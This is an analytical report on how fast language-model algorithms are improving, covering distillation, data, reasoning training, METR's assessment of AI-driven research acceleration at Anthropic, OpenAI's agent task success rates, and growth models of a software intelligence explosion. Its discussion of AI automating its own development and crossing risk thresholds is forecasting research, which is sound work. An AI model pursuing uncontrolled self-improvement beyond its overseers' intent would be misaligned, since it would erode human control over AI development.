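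Their result seems to conflict with that of Gundlach and colleagues because the two teams measured different things. Gundlach and colleagues started from the LSTMs of 2012 and measured loss on ordinary web text, while the other team started from a transformer and measured answers to test questions. Training on educational text can improve those answers a great deal without making the model much better at predicting an average web page. Data is therefore a weak explanation for the 22,000-fold gain, which comes from loss on Wikipedia and newspaper text, and a much stronger one for progress on benchmarks.

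### Compute that the totals leave out

Synthetic data and distillation can make a model seem to have taken far less compute to produce than it did. DistilBERT, a smaller copy of BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of BERT's training compute. Epoch AI uses this example to show how a single technique can produce a 30- to 40-fold gain.

That gain was possible only because someone had already trained BERT. Suppose the original took 100 units of compute and the copy took 3. Studies of algorithmic progress usually count only the copy's 3 units, which gives a 33-fold gain. Counting both models gives 103 units, slightly more than training the original alone. If ten teams each make a copy, the total is 130 units, or 13 per copy, and the gain is about 7.7-fold.

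Like Scher's catch-up estimates, the 33-fold gain is a fair guide to how quickly an ability spreads, but not to how much compute the next leading model will need. But distillation probably doesn't fully explain the fastest estimates, because some of the studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very rapid progress.

Byrnes thinks distillation matters even more for the cost of running models. As the largest models improve, so do the small models trained on their outputs. A small model can then give answers that used to require a large one, at a fraction of the price. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running models fell roughly threefold a year after adjusting for hardware, and Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason.

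### Progress with data and model size held fixed

Holding the data constant can isolate the gains from better methods, as in the speed contest where Muon set a record. Contestants use eight H100 graphics processors to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on a fixed collection of web text, and the fastest to reach a loss of 3.28 wins. Every record comes with its code and training log.

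Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), used these logs to estimate a yearly rate. The contest measures time, so he had AI systems estimate the tokens and FLOP behind each record. Nearly all the time saved came from using fewer FLOP, and faster software contributed a factor of only about 1.1 over the whole contest. He also had an AI system sort the records by type, and changes to the architecture accounted for the largest share. Altogether, training became roughly 30 times as efficient, or about 1.6 times a year over the seven years from GPT-2's release in 2019 to 2026.

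Measuring the gain over seven years is more sensible than measuring it from the contest's start in 2024, because contestants began with a deliberately old design and could use improvements that others had published since 2019. Over two years, a 30-fold gain would be 5.5 times a year. Some of the contestants' tricks may work only for this model and target. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said he does not expect all of them to scale, although a test at 1.5 billion parameters gave gains only slightly smaller than those at 124 million.

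Gundlach compares his rate with the LSTM experiments, which imply a 155-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 for models trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 1.58 times a year. He calls the match "suspiciously close". It is partly luck, because for 2019 to 2023, the only years that both cover, the experiments imply a total gain of 2.85 times and the contest implies 6.77 times.

Gundlach also made a rough estimate that includes data. Andrej Karpathy trained a model that matched the smallest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, using fewer than 10 billion tokens of educational web text. The original was probably trained on about 100 billion. An extra factor of 10 would raise the total gain to about 300 times, or 2.2 times a year. But much of that factor may come from using data properly, since OpenAI wasted compute by training GPT-2 on the same small dataset many times over.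 Gundlach guesses that better text alone contributed a factor of 2 to 4.

### Teaching models to reason

None of these experiments includes post-training, where some of the largest recent improvements have come from. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, estimated the gain from training a model to work through problems at length. They compared OpenAI's first reasoning models with GPT-4o, which was probably the model that OpenAI had built them on:

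1. Plot test scores against pre-training compute for OpenAI's ordinary models, and fit an S-shaped curve.
2. Find the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score.
3. Divide it by GPT-4o's compute.

The gain for o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, was about 9 times. Gains on two sets of competition mathematics, and for Anthropic's Claude models, were between 1 and 100 times, with a central estimate of around 10. The extra training probably used less than 20% of the compute that the original model had needed.

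Part of the improvement comes from longer answers, which take more compute each time the model is used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking as without it. Ho and Berg attribute roughly half of the gain to the new training and half to the longer answers.

The benefit of reasoning also depends on the task. About 10% of the benchmarks Ho and Berg looked at showed essentially no improvement, including one for identifying where a photograph was taken. Mathematics benefited much more, perhaps because a program can check the answers during training. The comparison depends on Ho and Berg having paired the right models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have not confirmed. The fitted curve also counts some progress from better methods as progress from compute, so the true gain from reasoning could be larger.

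### Adding up the parts

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, Byrnes takes most of this evidence to show that learning algorithms have improved slowly. He thinks that changes to them, apart from the transformer and its correct settings, have contributed less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. His estimate allows a factor of 2 to 3 for mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5 for the small refinements that Gundlach and colleagues studied, and perhaps 2 for everything they missed.

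He puts the remaining improvements in other categories. Changes that let a model handle long texts are important but hard to express as a saving in compute. The same is true of learning from human preferences and reasoning at length, which let a model do things it could not do before. Engineers also put much effort into making programs run faster on particular chips. Those gains cannot continue forever, because a chip can do useful work at most 100% of the time.

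This makes Byrnes sceptical of Dario Amodei's guess that methods improve about fourfold a year, which would compound to about 16,000-fold (4⁷) over seven years. He suspects that some of this is double-counting. Suppose a company's chips do useful work 60% of the time. The company buys many more chips, the share of useful time drops to 40% because the chips wait for one another, and engineers bring it back to 60%. The company could call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. But an estimate of its compute based on the number of chips and the usual 60% already includes that gain.

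Byrnes checked his account against Karpathy's nanochat, which matches GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests for $73. OpenAI's original run cost about $43,000, so the cost has fallen about 600-fold in seven years. His suggested breakdown is:

- 6 times from cheaper hardware
- 5 times from better learning algorithms
- 2.5 times from faster software
- 8 times from better data

These factors multiply to 600, but Byrnes chose them to do so. Gundlach estimates that hardware prices improved about 11-fold between 2019 and 2024 alone, which would leave much less for the other three factors. Byrnes also says he has no experience training language models, and he takes many of his figures from Gundlach and colleagues, so his account is not independent support for theirs.

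A similar calculation applies to Ho's puzzle. At 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly the scale of DeepSeek-V3, the Chinchilla balance would give a gain of about 18 times. The lower of Forethought's two figures for mixture-of-experts models is 7 times, and Patel and Han's joint figure for recipes and data is about 15. Multiplied together, these come to about 1,900, or 3.5 times a year over six years. This estimate is crude because it combines results from different scales and tests. Overlap between the gains would make it too high, while missing items, such as synthetic data, would make it too low. Still, the known parts are enough for a rate of several times a year, though their product is about 500 times smaller than the million-fold gain that 10 times a year would give over six years. The most likely reason is that 10 times a year, if it is right at all, describes only the recent period in which post-training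 became important. Ho is unsure what the rate was before then.

### When compute stops growing

A gain that depends on scale stops growing when compute budgets stop growing. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that all use the same methods and differ only in compute, which rises each year as it has for frontier models. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM improves by about 63% a year, but their gain over an ordinary transformer stays constant at a factor of 2. The apparent 63% improvement comes entirely from larger budgets and would disappear if compute stayed level.

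The historical gain also shrinks when compute is held at 10¹⁸ FLOP throughout. Forethought notes that the total gain in the first version of the paper then falls from 21,400 to 155 times. It spreads both gains over 2017 to 2025, so the halving time rises from about 7 months to 13. Gundlach measures the 155-fold gain over a longer period, 2012 to 2023, which would make the halving time about 18 months. Nearly all of the remaining gain comes from the transformer, so a small developer who already uses one has seen much slower progress than the headline rates suggest. The companies with the largest budgets have gained the most from the same inventions.

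New inventions could also become harder to find. If a method's advantage grows with scale, researchers with fixed budgets would have to recognise the method while its advantage is still small enough to be mistaken for luck.

Better data and post-training may not depend on growing budgets in the same way. Epoch AI points out that models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which fits an explanation based on data better than one based on scale. It is unclear how long this can continue. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested were selected from the same archive of web pages, and the gains from choosing more carefully from a fixed stock are limited. Reasoning training may also need scale, because it seems to work badly on small models, which rarely find a right answer to learn from. Forethought found no study that measures how the gain from reasoning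 training changes with compute.

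## Whether progress has sped up since 2024

Anthropic and OpenAI both report that their models do a growing share of the companies' research. The conclusion many people draw from this, that AI is already speeding up its own development, combines three claims that need different evidence.

The claim that capabilities are rising faster is the easiest to test. Analysts can score older and newer models on the same scale and check whether the scores climb more steeply in the later period. To show that algorithms are improving faster, they also need figures for training compute, because developers may simply have begun to increase it more quickly. The claim that AI is causing the acceleration is the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe what a company would have achieved without its AI tools. Researchers instead check whether the timing fits and try to rule out other causes, such as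 more staff, more chips for experiments or more spending on data.

Suppose a developer's models gain 14 points a year on some scale, 7 from growing compute and 7 from better methods. If the pace doubles to 28 points while compute grows as before, better methods must add 21 points, three times as many as they used to. But if faster compute growth accounts for the extra 14 points, the pace of algorithmic progress hasn't changed.

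### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI builds the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which predicts scores from a model's capability C and a test's difficulty D:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here *a* determines how quickly scores on that test rise with capability. Epoch AI chooses all these values together to fit the published results as closely as possible. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), counted 37 benchmarks in the index. The units are arbitrary, with the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130.

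In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI used data up to December 2025 and estimated that the best score had risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. The new rate was about 15 points a year, which implies an old rate of about 8. AI assistance probably didn't cause the change, because developers hardly used coding agents (programs that write and run code by themselves) until 2025. The faster rise doesn't show that algorithms improved faster, because the index doesn't account for compute.

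The public record shows one clear acceleration, in 2024, and a fairly steady rate since then. A Russian account of OpenAI's measurements, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), cites Epoch AI's estimate that its index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is 17% faster, but the two versions may not use the same tests, so the difference could mean very little.

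### Time horizons

METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, also point to a change around 2024. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that the horizon doubled every seven months, and noted that the pace might have risen in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months. *METR Time Horizons* points out that only six data points supported the faster pace. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks, removed flawed ones and found a much faster trend.

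| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 2019 to 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| METR, January 2026, for models since 2024 | 89 days | about 17 times |
| Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, mid-2026 | about 4 months | about 8 times |

METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The estimated doubling time of about four months agrees well with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, a five-point rise in the index corresponds to one doubling of the time horizon, so 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months. The two estimates agree partly because the rule is based on models that have both scores.

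The time horizon can no longer show whether progress sped up again in 2026. The longest task in the set takes a person about 30 hours, according to Todd, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. METR could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and a model twice as capable might have got the same result.

METR also publishes the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, which is much shorter and therefore still measurable. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 4 hours 49 minutes at the 50% level but 27 minutes at the 80% level, where it was no better than older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Todd put Opus 4.6 at about an hour at the 80% level, and in May he predicted about six hours for Mythos from its score on Anthropic's internal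 index. In September, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) gave METR's result for Mythos as three hours on the blog Noahpinion. Three hours is still a large gain over Opus 4.6, released only two months before Mythos, but a jump by one model is weak evidence of a new trend.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outsiders can usually test only released models, which may be months behind a company's best internal models. METR avoided this limit by working inside Anthropic, and published its findings on 5 November 2026 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

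METR's study of Anthropic lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

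METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main measurement behind this judgement used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimated that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, a figure quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* At the faster rate, Anthropic makes roughly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. The table lists this estimate with METR's other results and two figures from Anthropic's system cards, the documents that a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks.

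| Estimate | Rate compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | at least 1.5 times |

The 95% interval covers only the statistical uncertainty within one analysis. The second row better shows how far the result can be trusted, and its lower end would mean almost no acceleration. METR offered two explanations for why the estimate is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case its own series could be more reliable.

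The answer also depends heavily on unreleased models. METR had scores for three that finished training between July and October 2026, which is why its estimate is higher than the one in the Haiku card (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at released models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged rate of progress, but he thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading.

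### From faster scores to their cause

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. If so, the acceleration is evidence of faster progress in methods, including algorithms, data and post-training. If compute and methods contributed equally before October 2025, and compute's contribution has not changed, methods would now have to contribute about 2.8 times as much as before to raise the total rate 1.9-fold. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, wrote that gains in compute efficiency seemed to be a very large part of the acceleration.

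METR is less certain about AI's role. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80%, but thought that other factors had probably influenced the first rise in late 2025. The 80% applies to the increase in the rate, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the rate was 1.9 times the old one, AI accounted for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI the rate would have been roughly 1.2 times the old one. Researchers told METR that they mostly used the models as assistants and that few contributions were fully autonomous.

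Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR disclosed that most of the evidence it found most informative was removed. METR also said that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The estimate is therefore an expert judgement by people who saw the data.

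Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on the day of publication that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In his statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing what drove the speed-up could help others go faster, and promised Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

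In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also found that Anthropic's report, published in August, "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

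### OpenAI's research tasks and Anthropic's automation index

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI used internal data to estimate how often its agents finished research tasks without human help, grouping the tasks by how long they would take a person.

| Human time needed | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
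| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. So if the tasks were comparable, the length of task at which the agents succeed about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. But OpenAI warns that its staff could have changed which tasks they delegated as the models improved.

Agents' success rate also varied with the kind of work: 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the software that runs finished models for users. OpenAI's researchers said that people still supplied most of the main ideas behind its latest models, although one pre-training specialist said that an agent had suggested important ones.

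Use of the agents has grown much faster than their success rate. By October they did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, up from 0.5 earlier in the year. The median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 at list prices, 62% more than in September. Hours of agent work are an input and a poor measure of how much research gets done. When the agents were still doing 3.1 days of work per researcher, eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that OpenAI had not shown a matching rise in scientific output. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI had also given its researchers much more compute.

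If AI assistance had caused most of a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic, we would expect a sizeable effect at OpenAI too, since its staff rely heavily on similar tools. But OpenAI's rate of 16.4 index points a year is only 1.17 times Epoch AI's estimate for the field. The comparison is rough, because it mixes two versions of the index and overlapping periods, and OpenAI's agents may have become useful later. Calculating OpenAI's rate by METR's method, with unreleased models included and OpenAI's own earlier pace as the baseline, would be much more informative.

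Anthropic's automation index sorts the company's research work by how large a part Claude plays, from none to fully autonomous. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Naam notes that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of tasks but completed none autonomously. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A rising share also doesn't have to mean faster progress, because Claude could lead the work at the same speed as the people who led it before.

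### Why self-reported productivity is weak evidence

In an Anthropic survey of 130 employees in March 2026, the median estimate was that the AI model Mythos Preview raised output fourfold, The Decoder reported. By October, staff who answered informal Slack polls put the effect of the best internal model at about twelvefold. METR considered these polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

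A 2025 experiment shows how wrong such estimates can be. METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. According to the abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had reduced their time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%.

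Those were early-2025 tools, and newer ones probably help. In a later experiment, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time by 18% for programmers who had also taken part in the first one, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4%. METR thinks both figures may be too low because the people and tasks that benefited most from AI tended to be missing from the experiment. The study is therefore poor evidence of the size of the gain, but it gives no reason to trust self-reports more.

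People can also mean different things by "four times as productive". METR's May 2026 survey of technical workers asked separately about speed and the value of the work, since someone may use AI to quickly finish a task that was barely worth doing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a stricter meaning, which is that Anthropic would value its AI tools as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour.

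OpenAI came closer to that by asking 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If a team would do equally well with agents and 60% of its people, the agents are worth as much to it as a 1.7-fold increase in staff (1/0.6). This estimate is also only opinion and comes from a different company, but it is far below the twelvefold gain in the Slack polls.

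Counting code avoids the problem of mistaken beliefs but can overstate productivity gains. Anthropic's developers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, which the company says "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used standard economic models to calculate that the increase still implies more than a doubling of a researcher's output. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and he notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

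Even an accurate measure of researchers' productivity gains would not give the pace of progress, because experiments also need compute. Todd estimates that a 1.6-fold gain in labour productivity, a figure he cites from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, speeds up progress about 1.2-fold. One simple formula that fits this is to raise the labour gain to the power 0.4, so a fourfold gain would speed up progress 1.7-fold and a twelvefold gain 2.7-fold. METR's estimate of 1.9 is therefore compatible with a large effect on individual researchers, but estimates based on self-reports could fall almost anywhere between 1.2 and 3.

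### Catching up with the leaders

Anthropic used to trail its competitors on the ECI, so it may have improved unusually fast by adopting what others already knew. Todd raised this possibility in May, when Mythos seemed to represent six months of progress in two on Anthropic's index but looked about normal on Epoch AI's scale. A reader pointed out that both comparisons used the same data from Anthropic. Mythos was far above the trend line for Anthropic's earlier models but close to the one for all companies' models, as one would expect if Anthropic was catching up.

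Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November) also attributes much of Anthropic's public acceleration to catching up. This explanation would fail if Anthropic kept its new pace for a year or so after passing all its rivals. METR's estimate of 1.4 with every developer included already suggests that catching up doesn't explain all of the acceleration. But that estimate includes Anthropic's unreleased models, so it isn't independent evidence of a faster pace at other developers.

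Faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, according to the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites. They left open how much came from AI. Their finding is compatible with METR's, because METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training but not in staff, data or experiments. If these inputs stopped growing faster but models kept improving at the new rate, the spending explanation would be wrong.

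### A slow period before the speed-up

A speed-up is relative to some earlier period, and METR acknowledges that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Some evidence for this comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who released the pre-training loss of the company's main models on text held out of training. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and has improved considerably since GPT-5.3. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Pachocki called recent progress "surprisingly slow", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*.

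Pre-training at OpenAI may therefore have stalled and then recovered, and a recovery can look like an acceleration. But the loss figures are based on only a little held-out text, and changes in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens can shift them. They also leave out post-training, which seems to have produced most of OpenAI's gains in those years.

METR's baseline starts in March 2024, almost exactly when the field's rate of progress on the ECI rose from about 8 points a year to 15, so the baseline period was not slow for the field as a whole. A longer baseline would therefore make the field's recent pace look more unusual. A slow baseline period could still be the right explanation for Anthropic alone. Extending Anthropic's own series further back would refute that explanation if the earlier rate turned out to be no higher.

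### Benchmarks made of well-specified tasks

All of these indices rely on tasks that a program or an answer key can score. Much research work is harder to score, and METR says its estimate may overstate the real improvement for this reason.

Naam makes this objection using OpenAI's own data. In September he calculated that the company's agents reached 80% success only on research tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes, and that July's results were no better than the average for January to July. Based on the ECI of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model at the time, he would have expected about four hours. With newer data in November, he calculated 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. He concluded that the gap between benchmarks and real work was growing.

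If real tasks were always 16 times harder than benchmark tasks, both series would rise at the same rate, so a constant difference is not evidence against an acceleration. Naam's stronger evidence is the slow growth of the real-task figure, but that growth depends on the level of success he chose. On tasks of two to eight hours, the success rate rose substantially between March and October. OpenAI's agents seem to have become much better at difficult tasks while remaining unreliable at easy ones, much as Claude Opus 4.5 did on METR's tests. The 80% figure matters more to a company that wants to leave agents unsupervised, but a rise from 23% to 46% can save a lot of work where researchers check the results and try again.

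The changing mix of tasks affects both sides of this argument. If staff give the agents harder and vaguer work as the models improve, a flat success rate can hide real progress. OpenAI could avoid this problem by running each new model on a fixed sample of past research tasks, including the messy ones. Naam would be wrong if the task length at 80% success doubled every few months on that sample. If that length stayed near 15 minutes while the index kept climbing, the acceleration would be mostly limited to benchmarks.

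Neither result would show how much of the change is due to AI. The most direct test would be for a company to take AI agents away from randomly chosen teams for a few months and compare their progress with that of the other teams. The company would have to assign the teams rather than let them opt in, because METR's later experiment suggests that the people who gain most from AI are the least likely to volunteer.

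## Whether AI research done by AI can keep accelerating

METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, but the pace won't necessarily keep rising. AI could double the speed of research just once. For acceleration to continue without more staff or chips, each improvement in AI has to speed up research enough to offset the greater difficulty of the next one. Forecasters call this continued acceleration a software intelligence explosion, and most of them study it with a model of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995.

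### The standard model

Let A be the efficiency of algorithms, so that A doubles when the compute needed for a given result halves. Let E be cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done so far. The model assumes:

A = E^r

The exponent r is the return to research. If r is 1, doubling all the research ever done doubles efficiency. If r is 2, efficiency quadruples, and if r is 0.5, it rises by 41%.

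While people do the research, the amount of effort depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, effort depends on efficiency, because algorithms that need half the compute let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. In suitable units, the effort added at each moment therefore equals A:

dE/dt = A = E^r

Dividing by E gives the growth rate of cumulative effort, E^(r − 1). Efficiency grows r times as fast:

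growth rate of A = r × E^(r − 1)

Efficiency, E, can only rise. If r is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up without limit. If r is below 1, the exponent is negative, so efficiency keeps improving but ever more slowly. If r is exactly 1, growth stays constant.

Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table starts from an assumed first doubling time of one year.

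| Doubling of efficiency | r = 2 | r = 1.07 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 11.5 months | 24 months |
| Third | 6 months | 11 months | 48 months |
| Tenth | 2 weeks | 8 months | 512 years |

If r is 2, efficiency doubles infinitely many times within 41 months in the model. Real algorithms would reach some limit first, which Forethought assumed to be between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times their efficiency when AI takes over the research. If r is 1.07, growth still accelerates, but efficiency has to double about 15 times before the pace of improvement doubles, and algorithms would by then be some 40,000 times as efficient. How far r is above the threshold therefore matters more than whether it crosses it.

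### Estimates of r

If efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. For example, if both triple each year, r is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

In a March 2025 Forethought report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded that AI software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which would put r above 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares that report with several others, including a later Forethought report by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, a 2024 survey of methods by Ege Erdil and others, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

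| Estimate | Data | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and others | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1 to 4 |

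Most of the ranges for r extend well above and below 1. Errors in the assumed rate of algorithmic progress directly affect estimates of r. If research effort triples each year, Ho's best guess of a 10-fold yearly gain in efficiency (range 2 to 50) gives an r of 2.1 (range 0.6 to 3.6). Writing for Epoch AI, Ho says that replacing the usual 3-fold rate with a 10-fold rate should raise estimates of r several-fold, but the formula raises them only 2.1-fold because r depends on the logarithm of the rate. The growth rates for efficiency and research effort must also cover the same period, and the 10-fold rate may hold only for recent years.

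The spread of techniques between fields adds another error to estimates of r. When vision researchers adopt a method from language processing, the data on vision include the gain but not the work that produced it. If that outside effort grew faster than the number of vision researchers, the estimate of r for vision will be too high.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Researchers can make each discovery only once. Tadepalli says some easy gains are now used up, such as removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and data. In farming and semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors.

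The objection that research gets harder over time is weaker than it first seems, because r compares actual progress with actual effort and so already includes the past rise in difficulty. Acceleration could still stall if AI systems run out of research ideas sooner than people do. In a METR experiment that Cunningham and his co-authors describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training contest in which Muon set a record. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off at a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding more, at an estimated $2,500 of labour for each 1% speedup. The agents' curve comes from a single run on one problem, so it is only weak evidence about research in general.

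### Compute for experiments

AI systems doing research would have to test their ideas, and tests need chips. Most of the researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said their field already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute.

Ho and Whitfill combine labour and compute in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas formula:

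effort = labour^(1/3) × compute^(2/3)

If compute is fixed, doubling AI labour raises research effort by only 26% (2^(1/3) = 1.26). The return to research effort, r, must then exceed 3 rather than 1 for progress to keep accelerating. Rough estimates for a leading company put annual growth, in logarithmic units, at 1.1 for efficiency, 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for staff. Dividing efficiency growth by the weighted growth of compute and staff gives an r of 1.1 / (⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85), or just under 1. With compute fixed, the effective return is a third of that, about 0.3.

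Labour may be an even poorer substitute for compute than this formula assumes. A more general version has an extra constant, ρ:

effort = (½ labour^ρ + ½ compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

As ρ approaches 0, this becomes a Cobb-Douglas formula with equal weights. When ρ is negative, fixed compute caps effort. The table shows how much effort rises when labour alone increases.

| Value of ρ | 2 times the labour | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited |
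|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 times | 3.2 times | 10 times | no ceiling |
| −0.2 | 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 6.0 times | 32 times |
| −0.5 | 1.4 times | 2.3 times | 3.3 times | 4 times |

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses −0.2 to illustrate the argument and gives a ceiling of about 30. That would allow a very large acceleration before compute stopped it, while a ceiling of 4 would not.

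Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily labour can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Tadepalli reports that the result depended on what they counted as compute. When they counted all research compute, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means labour can replace compute fairly easily. When they counted only experiments at the scale of the largest models, it was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which labour cannot replace compute at all.

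The two results assume different things about how large an experiment must be to be useful. If small experiments are enough, a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency lets a team run ten times as many on the same chips, and the threshold for r returns to 1. But if a test needs as many operations as the largest training run, the number of tests stays the same even as algorithms improve. Some evidence supports this pessimistic view. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale.

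### Gains that need larger training runs

If some inventions help more at larger scale, as the LSTM experiments suggest, part of the measured progress came from growing training budgets. Estimates of r assume that research produced all of it. Cunningham and his co-authors summarise the LSTM work as showing progress of about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the leading models and 1.5-fold at small scale. If research effort triples each year, r is 0.83 at the 2.5-fold rate and 0.37 at the 1.5-fold rate.

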